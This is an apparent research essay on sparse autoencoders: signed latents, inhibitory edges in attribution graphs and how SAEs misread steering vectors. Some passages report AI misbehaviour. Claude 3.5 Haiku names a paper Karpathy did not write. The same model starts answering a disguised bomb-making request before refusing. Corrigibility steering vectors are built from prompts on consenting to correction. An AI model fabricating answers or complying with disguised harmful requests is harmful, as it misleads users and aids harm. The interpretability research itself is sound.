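Even if every judgement is right, about four in five AbsTopK latents don't have opposite meanings on their two sides. The most common kind has a clear meaning on only one side, like an ordinary latent. At layer 12, out of every 100 latents, about 56.4 have one clear side and 29.7 have two. That makes about 116 clear sides out of the 200 available, since each latent is equivalent to a tied pair. This fits the poor reconstruction that Nelson and colleagues found, because a tied partner is wasted on a feature that doesn't need one.

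Still, 20% would be a lot of opposites, though the comparison with TopK supports that figure less than it seems to. A TopK latent never has a negative activation, so its "negative side" can only be the inputs with negative pre-activations. Training gives those inputs no reason to have anything in common, so we'd expect the judge to find few opposites among them. The 2% to 3% for TopK therefore doesn't measure how often the judge sees an opposition between two clear but unrelated meanings, which would take a baseline of mismatched lists. If the judge called 15% of those opposites, the same kind of error could account for most of the 20%.

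## Whether the two signs of one latent have opposite meanings

In May 2026, Wieciech and colleagues introduced another signed SAE, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE. Their blinded audit of it included mismatched lists, which paired sides taken from different latents. The judges called the two sides of a single latent unrelated about as often as they did the mismatched sides.

### A signed latent with a dead zone

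An AbsTopK latent tends to activate on irrelevant text. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE addresses this by giving each latent a dead zone, a range of values around zero in which it outputs nothing. It extends the Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which determines whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. An ordinary penalty on total activation makes every active value too small. A Gated SAE avoids this shrinkage by applying the penalty only to the part that determines whether a latent is active.

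Each latent first measures how far the input lies along its decoder direction $d$, starting from the decoder bias:

$$t = d \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}).$$

A gate then computes $\pi = \alpha t + \beta$ and compares it with two learned thresholds, $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$. The activation is

$$a = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(g^+ t + m) & \text{if } \pi > \delta^+ \\ -\mathrm{ReLU}(-g^- t + m) & \text{if } \pi < -\delta^- \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

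where the gains $g^+$ and $g^-$ and the offset $m$ are also learned. The table runs three inputs through a latent with $\alpha = 1$, both thresholds and both gains at 1, and $\beta = m = 0$.

| $t$ | Gate | Activation | Non-negative Gated latent | Signed latent with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | positive | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.6 | closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | negative | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The latent in the last column subtracts the threshold from every active value. On artificial data with 128 known axes, an SAE with latents of this kind gave coefficients about 20% too small, while those from the Sign-Aware Gated SAE were 4% to 5% too small.

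Two of the three terms in the training loss are the reconstruction error and a penalty on each gate for going beyond its thresholds on either side. These two alone would provide very little useful training signal for the gate, because its decision is a step. A small change in $\pi$ usually leaves the reconstruction unchanged, while the penalty always pushes $\pi$ back towards the dead zone.

The third term, the auxiliary loss, solves this by using the amount by which $\pi$ passes a threshold as a temporary activation. For the three inputs above, these amounts are 2, 0 and −1, as in the last column. They change smoothly once the gate is open, so reducing the error of a reconstruction built from them trains the gate to select useful latents. The loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values don't distort the directions.

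Training fails without the auxiliary loss. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, only about two latents were active per token whatever the strength of the penalty, and 98% of latents were dead (never active). $R^2$, the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs, was 0.35 instead of 0.74. Changing the weight of the auxiliary loss tenfold made no real difference to reconstruction at a given sparsity.

### How much width signed latents could save

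Suppose a model has $N$ features, and a share $p$ of them belong to pairs with exactly opposite directions. A non-negative SAE needs one latent per feature, so its width is $H = N$. A signed SAE needs one latent for each of the $pN/2$ pairs and one for each of the $(1-p)N$ remaining features:

$$H_{\pm} = (1-p)N + \frac{pN}{2} = H\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right).$$

If 10% of features belong to opposing pairs and each pair shares one latent, the width falls from 32,768 to about 31,130. It would halve only if every feature had an opposite.

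Signed latents are also slightly larger. In a model with $d$-dimensional activations, each latent has a direction of $d$ numbers, plus a few others that both kinds of SAE need. The signed version adds three: two thresholds and a second gain. It has fewer parameters overall if

$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)(d + 3) < d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{6}{d+3} .$$

For $d = 2{,}048$, the break-even is 0.29%, or about 96 features out of 32,768. (The paper's main text gives 0.39%, based on four extra numbers, but an ordinary Gated latent already has one of them, a gain.) Wieciech and colleagues now recommend a simpler version with one threshold and one gain, which reconstructs just as well. Separate thresholds were redundant because shifting the gate's bias $\beta$ has the same effect.

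The formula works well where its assumptions hold. On the artificial data with 128 axes, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE with 128 latents matched the reconstruction error of a Gated SAE with 256 latents to within 0.1%. A Gated SAE with 128 latents had a 30% higher error.

### Half width against full width

Wieciech and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They compared Sign-Aware Gated SAEs of width 16,384 with ordinary Gated SAEs of width 32,768, at an average of 64 active latents per token. A positive difference in $R^2$ means the signed SAE reconstructed better. The counts of live latents are approximate, calculated from the share of dead latents.

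| Model and site | Difference in $R^2$ | Dead, signed | Dead, Gated | Live, signed | Live, Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP output | +0.016 | 0% | 74% | 16,400 | 8,600 |
| Pythia, attention output | −0.008 | 57% | 92% | 7,000 | 2,600 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0005 | 0% | 54% | 16,400 | 15,000 |
| SmolLM3, MLP output | +0.022 | 0% | 82% | 16,400 | 5,900 |
| SmolLM3, attention output | −0.007 | 32% | 94% | 11,100 | 1,900 |
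| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | 16% | 57% | 13,800 | 14,200 |

The signed SAE, at half the width of the Gated SAE, did better on both MLP outputs, about equally well on both residual streams, and slightly worse on both attention outputs. The difference in width overstates the saving, because most of the Gated SAE's extra latents were dead. On Pythia's MLP output, the Gated SAE had about 8,600 live latents both at width 16,384 and at twice that width. The signed SAE had nearly twice as many live latents as the wider Gated SAE it outperformed.

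These results are therefore weak evidence that one signed latent can replace two non-negative ones. A Gated SAE with few dead latents would be a better test. The closest comparison to this is on the residual streams, where a Gated SAE of the same width as the signed SAE tied with it in Pythia. In SmolLM3, the Gated SAE reconstructed slightly better and had fewer dead latents.

Having live latents isn't enough for good reconstruction, though. On Pythia's MLP output, a full-width AbsTopK SAE had no dead latents, but its $R^2$ was only 0.67, compared with 0.71 for the Gated SAE. Nelson and colleagues also got poor reconstructions from AbsTopK.

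The full-width Sign-Aware Gated SAE collapsed on SmolLM3's residual stream. Its average $R^2$ was about zero at 64 active latents, while every other SAE there reached at least 0.99. Its lowest $R^2$ was −4.3, far worse than always predicting the average would give. The half-width version didn't collapse, and the paper's abstract presents this as an advantage of the smaller width.

The appendix corrects this explanation. The collapse began within a few steps of the start of threshold training, and 12 new runs all collapsed, whether that training started early or late. Many half-width trial runs had also collapsed. The runs that avoided collapse had a setting that resets a dead latent's thresholds when training restarts the latent. The half-width SAE in the main results had this setting and the full-width one didn't, so the difference between them can't be attributed to width.

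### Judging the two sides blind

One latent in Pythia is positive on sentences about education-reform groups such as Parent Revolution, and negative on mentions of Rupert Murdoch's media companies and on corporate sales text. Wieciech and colleagues call this their motivating case, although the two sides are not opposites. An AI assistant wrote the descriptions from the latent's strongest examples, and the researchers warn that such examples are selected and not blinded.

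They therefore audited 150 latents from the half-width SAEs, chosen before anyone had looked at the text. There were 25 for each combination of model and site, and all were active with both signs. For each side of a latent, two language-model judges received 12 passages with the activating token highlighted. Eight were among that side's strongest examples, and four were random examples. The passages had no labels or activation values, and each judge received them in a different random order, with the two sides sometimes swapped.

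The judges first described each side, then classified the relation between the sides as opposition, same domain but not opposed, unrelated, or impossible to determine. Mixed in with the signed latents were several kinds of control:

- 30 mismatched pairs, each combining sides from two different latents
- 30 AbsTopK latents
- 30 pairs of Gated latents, matched to have directions as opposed as possible
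- 12 items in which both lists came from the same side of one latent
- 10 items with known answers.

Among the 135 latents on which the judges reached a consensus, they found an opposition in two. That is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.7%. They found none among the mismatched pairs. The most common verdict was "unrelated", at similar rates in every group:

| Where the two sides came from | Judged unrelated |
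|---|---|
| One Sign-Aware Gated latent | 64% |
| Two different latents, mismatched | 65% |
| One AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two Gated latents with opposed directions | 63% |

Before the audit, Wieciech and colleagues registered the prediction that signed latents would do better than mismatched pairs. The data didn't support it (p = 0.70 and 0.55).

One rare exception is a latent in Pythia's residual stream that separates concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones. Both judges independently described it this way.

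The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They recognised all four clear opposites among the items with known answers, but when both lists came from the same side of one latent, they saw a relation only 75% of the time. Some of the 64% are therefore probably related in ways the judges missed.

The bigger limitation is that both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents, and they can't identify an opposition unless they can describe both sides. Even among those roughly 50 latents, two oppositions is about 4%. The sample also favoured finding opposites because it excluded every latent that used only one sign.

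This is much lower than the rate Zhu and colleagues reported, where a language model judged 20% of AbsTopK latents to have clear and opposite sides. They used a different language model, with 230 active latents per token instead of 64, so the true rates could differ. But the blinded audit also found that opposition was rare in AbsTopK latents, and it included mismatched pairs, which the earlier classification lacked. Much of the 20% is probably due to a judge that labeled sides as opposite too readily.

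### Pushing a latent both ways

Wieciech and colleagues then intervened on 146 of the same 150 latents. To set a latent to a chosen value $a^*$, they changed the model's activations along its decoder direction and nowhere else:

$$x' = x + (a^* - a)\,d .$$

They set each latent to seven values, from near the bottom of its usual negative range to near the top of its usual positive range, in 12 passages where it was active. They recorded how much the log-probability of every possible next token changed at the two extreme values. The latent's score is the correlation between these two sets of changes, with the sign reversed. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary vocabulary of three tokens.

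| Next token | Change when pushed up | Pushed down, case A | Pushed down, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "school" | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| "river" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "paper" | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Score** | | **+1** | **−1** |

In case A, pushing the latent down reverses the effect of pushing it up. In case B, both pushes promote the same tokens and suppress the same others, as they would if either push simply disrupted the model. The score ignores the size of the effects, so case A gets the full +1 even though the downward push is half as effective as the upward one.

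| What the researchers pushed | Score |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware Gated latents, Pythia | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Sign-Aware Gated latents, SmolLM3 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, same length | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Pairs of opposed Gated latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The Sign-Aware Gated latents averaged 0.83, with the lowest score on SmolLM3's attention output. The effects grew fairly steadily across the seven values. The edits weren't just breaking the model, since they hardly changed its overall loss.

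We can split the effect of any push into a part $L$ that reverses when the push reverses, and a part $Q$ that stays the same:

$$\Delta_{\text{up}} = L + Q, \qquad \Delta_{\text{down}} = -L + Q .$$

If $L$ and $Q$ are uncorrelated across tokens, the score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L) - \mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(L) + \mathrm{Var}(Q)} .$$

A score of 0.83 means that the reversing part has about 11 times the variance of the other part. For the random directions, the reversing part has less than half the other part's variance.

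As a push gets smaller in a smooth network, $L$ shrinks in proportion and $Q$ shrinks faster, so a small enough push along almost any direction would score close to 1. A high score therefore shows that the model responds almost linearly over the latent's usual range. This is useful to know for steering, but a latent can score high without representing a concept with two ends.

Random directions are also a weak control, because language models are more sensitive to changes along some directions than others. For this reason, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) compares SAE latents with principal components of real activations as well as with random directions. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), SAE directions changed the output more than the baseline in some cases and less in others, depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity. Directions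 taken from real activations might have scored much higher here than random ones did.

### Why the opposed pairs failed

Wieciech and colleagues conclude that a single signed latent implements one axis, but a pair of opposed Gated latents doesn't. They take the similar scores for AbsTopK as evidence that allowing both signs is what matters.

But non-negativity alone can't be the cause, because an AbsTopK latent is equivalent to a tied pair of non-negative latents. Activating one latent in the pair and then the other makes the same edits as pushing the AbsTopK latent up and then down, so the pair would get the same score, between 0.83 and 0.99.

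The Gated pairs were probably a poorer match. The researchers paired latents by choosing the most opposed directions available, which doesn't guarantee a cosine near −1. If the cosine were only −0.3, most of what one latent writes would have no counterpart in the other, and any disruption common to both could dominate the score. Sun and colleagues did steer in both directions with strongly antipodal pairs, although they measured success by the topic of the continuation.

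The experiment does support the practical point that a signed latent offers a ready-made control that works in both directions, and that matching latents by direction was a poor way to build such a control from this Gated SAE. Subtracting the direction of a single Gated latent might work just as well as using a signed latent, as it did in the toy network that Bal audited. Comparing those two methods would be more useful, since someone steering with a non-negative SAE would try subtraction first.

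### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

The audit and the interventions are compatible because they measure different things. The judges looked at the inputs that activate each side of the latent, while the interventions measured how the latent's direction changes the output. Suppose adding the direction makes "recipe" more likely and "goalkeeper" less likely. Subtracting it has the opposite effect, so the latent scores +1 even though cooking and football aren't opposites.

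The score also doesn't depend on whether a latent's effect on the output is related to the inputs. A latent could be positive on cooking text and negative on football text, but mainly affect whether the next token is a comma.

A latent can also have a high score when its effect differs between passages. Pushing it up might favour "school" over "paper" in one passage and "the" over "a" in another. If pushing it down reverses the change in each passage, the score is high in both.

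Evidence suggests that a latent's effects vary with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many different contexts and compared how this changed the scores of all tokens. They used three kinds of non-negative SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found few latents whose removal changed the scores in one consistent direction. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, usually had effects spread over several directions. Latents that help the model copy from the prompt or follow its rules had effects with even less structure.

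Those latents still had a large effect on accuracy. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to sets of words, and the model had to supply the right label for a new list. Hoang and colleagues used only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing nine latents from the TopK SAE cut it to 18%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 94% on average. The right label changes from prompt to prompt, so it makes sense that the latents' effects on individual tokens change too.

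Hoang and colleagues didn't study signed SAEs, but the same thing could easily happen there, since the later layers of the language model are just as nonlinear. The two signs of a latent may have opposite effects, but what they affect can depend on the context.

### Why unrelated features would share a latent

Latents in Sign-Aware Gated SAEs commonly use both signs. At half width, between 8% and 77% of latents did, depending on the model and site. Wieciech and colleagues in one place treat this share as a lower bound on $p$, the share of features in opposed pairs, and conclude that signed latents easily pass the break-even point. But elsewhere they say it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on how many features have opposite meanings.

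The more cautious description is right. A latent counts as using both signs if it is positive on at least 32 held-out tokens and negative on at least 32 others, with non-negligible values in both cases. There are roughly 320,000 held-out tokens, so each sign needs to appear on only about one token in 10,000.

How often latents use both signs also depends heavily on the SAE. On a stricter measure, which counts only latents whose two signs are roughly balanced, between 4% and 28% of live latents qualified in the half-width Sign-Aware Gated SAEs, compared with between 71% and 96% in AbsTopK SAEs of the same width trained on the same activations. If two-sided latents mostly reflected opposites in the language model, we'd expect the two methods to agree much better. AbsTopK has no dead zone, which probably explains most of the difference.

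When there are too few latents, combining unrelated features in one latent can reduce reconstruction error. Suppose two features have unit-length directions with cosine $c \le 0$, and are equally common but never active together. If one signed latent must represent both, its best direction is along the difference between them. It then fails to reconstruct $(1+c)/2$ of their squared length, compared with an average of $(1-c^2)/2$ if it points along one feature.

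| Cosine between the features | Loss if the latent is shared | Loss if it follows one feature |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 37.5% |
| −0.2 | 40% | 48% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Two features with exactly opposite directions can share a latent without loss. If no other latent is available for the second feature, sharing is better than not sharing whenever the cosine between the two directions is negative, even if it is close to zero. Among 16,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the one most opposed to a given direction typically has a cosine of about −0.09 with it. Sharing would then lose 45.5% instead of 49.6%. This small gain does not depend on what the features mean.

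Wieciech and colleagues designed their SAE with contrasts such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" in mind, but they similarly conclude that the training loss doesn't reward pairing such concepts. It favours pairs of features that are strongly anticorrelated in the data, and these only occasionally form a contrast that people would name. Unrelated features can form antipodal pairs in toy networks for the same reason, but here the SAE itself could be creating the pairing.

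True opposites don't always end up on one latent either. In another toy test, the researchers placed 16 pairs of exactly opposite features in two dimensions. When two or more pairs were active at once, fewer than 5% of the pairs had a single latent that followed both features with the right signs. Opposites should be easier to capture in a language model because its features are less crowded than 16 pairs in two dimensions, but a language model also has far more than two features active at a time.

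## Features that suppress other features in circuit diagrams

In a signed latent, the minus sign belongs to the activation. In inhibition, it belongs to the connection between two features.

Researchers draw such connections in attribution graphs, which diagram the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from the units, called features, of a cross-layer transcoder trained to approximate all of the model's MLP layers together. For a given prompt, the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed and adds error terms to correct for the transcoder's inaccuracies. Each feature's pre-activation is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier in the model.

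The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly what $s$ writes feeds into what $t$ detects. The transcoder uses JumpReLU, so $a_s$ is never negative. An edge is therefore negative, or inhibitory, only when the weight is. (A feature could also suppress another by changing where the model attends, but these graphs leave that out because they hold attention fixed.)

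### A feature that the graph leaves out

Suppose a "can't answer" feature $C$ has two inputs. Feature $A$ is active whenever a user is talking to an assistant, and connects to $C$ with a weight of +2. Feature $K$ is active on familiar names, and connects to $C$ with a weight of −3. $C$ is active if its pre-activation is above zero.

| Name in the prompt | $A$ | $K$ | Edges into $C$ | Pre-activation of $C$ | Activation of $C$ |
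|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half familiar | 1 | 0.5 | +2, −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Famous | 1 | 1 | +2, −3 | −1 | 0 |

For the famous name, $C$ is inactive, so a graph of active features contains neither $C$ nor the edge of −3. The inhibition appears only for the half-familiar name, where it doesn't fully suppress $C$. $K$ may be missing too. If it affects the answer only through $C$, the graph has no path from $K$ to the output, and Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes with little influence on the output. The remaining graph would explain why the model named a sport, but not why it didn't refuse.

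### Known and unknown names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

This example simplifies a circuit that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

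In the Batkin graph, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features push harder towards an apology. The "can't answer" features get their input from features active in nearly any conversation between a user and the assistant, so refusal seems to be the default. The classifier neuron that is active unless it detects a spaniel's snout works in a similar way. "Unknown name" features add to the push towards an apology, and also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

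Lindsey and colleagues examined the same "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt to find out what turns the default off. All were inactive or weaker. Features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which provide the negative inputs to the "can't answer" features.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the circuit by changing activations in the model itself:

- Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
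- Inhibiting those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to produce a refusal, which they hadn't expected.

The first two results are good evidence that the connection has the sign shown in the graph, but weaker evidence of how much it matters in normal use, because the changes had to be large compared with the features' usual activations. Lindsey and colleagues also usually inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which the transcoder cannot produce. In the table, setting $K$ to 0 for the famous name raises $C$ to 2, its value for an unknown name. Setting $K$ to −1 raises $C$ to 5, which is higher than any real prompt could raise it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit explains only part of the behavior.

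The circuit also suggests why the model sometimes makes things up. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" features, whose low activity is the most important part of explaining the mistake. Strongly inhibiting the "known answer" and "known entity" features eventually led to a refusal. Recognising the name seems to have been enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model didn't have the answer.

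Detecting an unknown name doesn't lead to a refusal in every model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a language model in which detection isn't usefully connected to refusal. One direction in the model's activations perfectly separates fake entities from real ones, but it lowers the scores of refusal tokens. For the question "Capital of Norlandia?", a late layer already predicts "Nor", the start of the invented name, with about 99% probability. The part of the activation unrelated to detection, which mostly goes into copying the name, is typically about 12 times larger than the part along the detection direction.

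### Looking for suppressed features

Lindsey and colleagues could find the suppressed features because they had a second prompt on which those features were active. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts in this way, using features that are active on at least one of the two. They note a drawback, which is that choosing a contrasting prompt requires some idea of what the model might have done instead, whereas attribution graphs are attractive partly because researchers can explore them without a hypothesis. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* likewise computes effects only between non-zero features.

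The useful inactive features to include are those that would have been active without suppression. Including every inactive feature wouldn't help much, because there are tens of millions of them and many must have some negative input simply because directions overlap in superposition. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. $C$ qualifies for the famous name, since removing the edge of −3 raises its pre-activation from −1 to 2. But if a second feature also contributed −3, the pre-activation would be −4 and removing either edge alone would leave $C$ inactive, so the search would miss the most strongly suppressed features.

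Looking at the weights for all prompts at once has a similar problem. Many of these weights are also interference. One way to filter them out is to keep only connections between features that are often active together, but Ameisen and colleagues note that this removes the cases where one feature reliably prevents another from activating.

Inhibition can also disappear when researchers simplify a graph by grouping similar features. If one member of a group contributes +3 to an output and another −3, the group appears to contribute nothing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who built *ADAG*, a system that groups and describes features automatically, often saw features with similar inputs but opposite effects on the output. When they used standard clustering methods to group features from a set of questions about state capitals, 10% to 23% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects.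 Their own method, which compares inputs and effects separately, reduced this to 0.1% or less.

Negative edges to an output token are easier to find, because the token that researchers want to explain is always in the graph. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Haiku starts to answer a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, then breaks off with "However". One group of refusal features lowers the score of "However" and promotes "I", the usual first word of a direct refusal. So a negative edge from a refusal feature can favour another way of refusing rather than compliance.

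### A dog feature that suppresses cats

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in four steps. The model processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature, which the researcher must choose. Because the pre-activation can be negative, the graph can show what is suppressing an inactive feature.

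The graph of a cat feature in the image stream includes a text feature with many negative edges that is most active on the word "dog". The researchers call it a dog-suppressor, though it suppresses cats, and they suspected that it keeps cat features inactive when the prompt asks for a dog. To test this, they multiplied the activations of various features by negative numbers while the model generated images of 12 scenes, three times each. Three annotators judged the images without knowing which features had been changed.

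| Prompt | Features changed | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features | −60 | cat disappears in 32 of 36 images |
| Dog | Suppressor | −60 | cat appears in 0 of 36 |
| Dog | Dog features | −60 | cat appears in 1 of 36 (dog disappears in 29) |
| Dog | Dog features and suppressor | −20 and −30 | cat appears in 13 of 36 |

Removing the dog or reversing the suppressor alone is therefore not enough to produce a cat, but doing both works about a third of the time. Mazur and colleagues conclude that switching concepts requires changing both what is present and what suppresses the alternative. They add that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the dog features were at −20 in the last row and −60 in the row above. A run with the dog features at −20 and the suppressor unchanged would isolate the effect of reversing the suppressor.

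The larger problem is that these experiments reverse the suppressor instead of removing it. If the suppressor normally contributes −1 to a cat feature, multiplying its activation by 0 would remove that contribution, while multiplying by −30 changes it to +30. This strong push could produce cats even if the model wouldn't have drawn one without the suppressor. The last row is good evidence that the suppressor's direction works against cats, but only weak evidence that it keeps cats out of ordinary pictures of dogs.

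Inhibition in the same model can also be too weak to suppress a feature. For the prompt "a white stop sign", features for "white" contribute negatively to a red feature in the image stream, but features on the words "stop sign" contribute positively and outweigh them, so the sign usually comes out red. Because the red feature is active, both the positive and negative edges appear in its graph.

A feature that represents absence doesn't necessarily inhibit anything. Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness that were active on "without" in "a room without a cat". Amplifying them raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%. In this model, "without" seems to suppress cats less effectively than "dog" does. Suppressing the cat features directly removed the cat from all 80 images.

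### The claim that cell models are mostly inhibitory

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, March 2026) reported that circuits in Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells, are mostly inhibitory. Kendiukhov set one SAE latent at a time to zero and measured how the latents in later layers changed over 200 cells. In the main experiment, 120 source latents in Geneformer gave 52,116 edges that were large and consistent enough to count, and the study classified 80.1% of them as inhibitory. In the other three experiments, the figure ranged from 65.5% to 89.4%.

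The label is the wrong way round. Each edge takes its sign from

$$\Delta = a_{\text{target, source removed}} - a_{\text{target, source intact}},$$

and the study calls an edge inhibitory when this is negative. Suppose a target has an activation of 5 normally and 3 without the source. Then $\Delta = -2$, but the source was supporting the target. In an attribution graph, the same connection would be positive.

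This matches Kendiukhov's own explanation, in which targets on "inhibitory" edges depend on their sources, and "excitatory" edges result from disinhibition, where removing the source releases the target from suppression. Kendiukhov also writes that a DNA repair latent "drives" a DNA damage response latent, although the edge between them is −1.87. In ordinary usage, then, about 80% of the edges are excitatory and 20% are inhibitory, with the inhibitory share ranging from 10.6% to 34.5% across the four experiments.

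Even the corrected 20% is a rough estimate of how much features suppress one another, because removing a source measures its total effect, including effects through other features. If $A$ inhibits $B$ and $B$ inhibits $C$, removing $A$ raises $B$ and lowers $C$, so $A$ counts as supporting $C$ although both direct connections are inhibitory.

The SAEs could also create apparent inhibition because they are TopK SAEs, which allow only 32 active latents at a time. If removing a source makes one latent drop out of the top 32, another latent takes its place. The replacement's activation rises from zero even if nothing in the model had been suppressing it. Some of the 20% may come from this effect.

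The results also depend on which source latents are traced. In the first study, Kendiukhov picked the 30 latents in each layer with the best biological annotations. In a follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced all 4,065 sufficiently active latents in one layer of Geneformer and found that 8 of the 20 with the most edges had no annotation. The first study's selection would have excluded those 8.

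The follow-up also removed latents in groups of three. The combined effect was about 59% of the sum of the separate effects, which Kendiukhov interprets as redundancy. This interpretation also seems reversed, because the results look more like sources that are each necessary than like backups for each other. When a target needs both of two sources, removing either takes it from 1 to 0 and removing both does no more, so the combined effect is half the sum. If the sources are backups, the target changes only when both are removed, so the combined effect is larger than the sum. That happened in only 7 of 5,000 cases.

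Unlike a default attribution graph, an ablation study of this kind measures inactive targets as well as active ones, so it can detect a latent that becomes active when its suppressor is ablated.

### Inhibition between non-negative features

All of the features in these networks are zero or positive, so the suppression comes from the weights, as it does in GPT-2's suppression neurons. The target's pre-activation can still be negative, but only its separate inputs show whether anything suppressed it. For example, $C$ has a pre-activation of −1 when it receives inputs of +2 and −3, and so does a feature with no inputs and a bias of −1. In the first case, the model would have refused if it had not recognised a name, whereas the second feature is irrelevant to the input.

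The "known entity" and "unknown name" features in Haiku have opposite meanings, and one inhibits the other. Because they are separate, both can be weakly active on a half-familiar name. A single signed latent would be near zero both for that name and for text with no name.

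## Why sparse autoencoders misread steering vectors

Even if every feature in a language model is zero or positive, a steering vector can have negative coefficients, because researchers usually build steering vectors by subtraction. A contrastive steering vector comes from pairs of prompts that differ in whether they show some behaviour. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, one question asks the model whether it consents to becoming less helpful to users on free subscriptions. The positive prompt ends with the letter of the answer that consents, and the negative prompt ends with the letter of the other answer. If $h_n^+$ and $h_n^-$ are the residual-stream vectors at the answer letter for pair $n$, the steering vector is their mean difference:

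$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_n^+ - h_n^-\right).$$

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding the mean difference between positive and negative activations to the negative ones brings them closer on average to their positive partners (in squared distance) than adding any other fixed vector. The proof does not cover behaviour, but the mean difference also steered best in most of their tests. With corrigibility as the target, a Llama chat model gave the desired answer an average probability of 86% with the mean difference, 79% with a vector from a trained classifier, and 64% with one from principal components.

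If an SAE reconstructs both activations in each pair, its decoder bias cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$v \approx \sum_i \left(\bar a_i^{\,+} - \bar a_i^{\,-}\right) d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\bar a_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar a_i^{\,-}$ are its average activations on the positive and negative prompts. Any latent that is more active on the negative prompts gets a negative coefficient. If a latent for agreement averages 6 on the positive prompts and 0 on the negative ones, and a latent for refusal averages 0 and 4, the vector is $6\,d_{\text{agree}} - 4\,d_{\text{refuse}}$. A non-negative SAE that receives this vector as its input can't return the −4.

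Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) gave the first clear account of this problem in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Others had already run steering vectors through SAEs and found many latents that seemed irrelevant, and reconstructions that often steered worse than the original vectors. Mayne and colleagues used instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and a dataset of 340 corrigibility pairs, with 50 held out for testing. They took the steering vector from layer 14, where steering worked best, and decomposed it with a public SAE of 16,384 latents. They identified two separate causes of these failures.

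### A bias larger than the signal

A latent's pre-activation is $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, so if the input $x$ is the zero vector, only the encoder bias $b_i$ remains. The zero vector's decomposition should be empty, but Mayne and colleagues got nearly the same latents from it as from the corrigibility vector. The table lists the five most active latents for the corrigibility vector. The last column, obtained by subtraction, is the part that comes from the vector itself.

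| Latent | Steering vector | Zero vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | +5.98 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | +0.40 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | at most 10.74 | at least +11.90 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | +0.61 |

Of these five latents, the steering vector has the largest effect on latent 12695, but it comes only third in the SAE's list. Latent 12695 isn't among the top five for the zero vector, so its activation there can't exceed the fifth-highest. Latent 4888 comes first in the steering vector's list almost entirely because of its bias. Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, gave the same top two latents.

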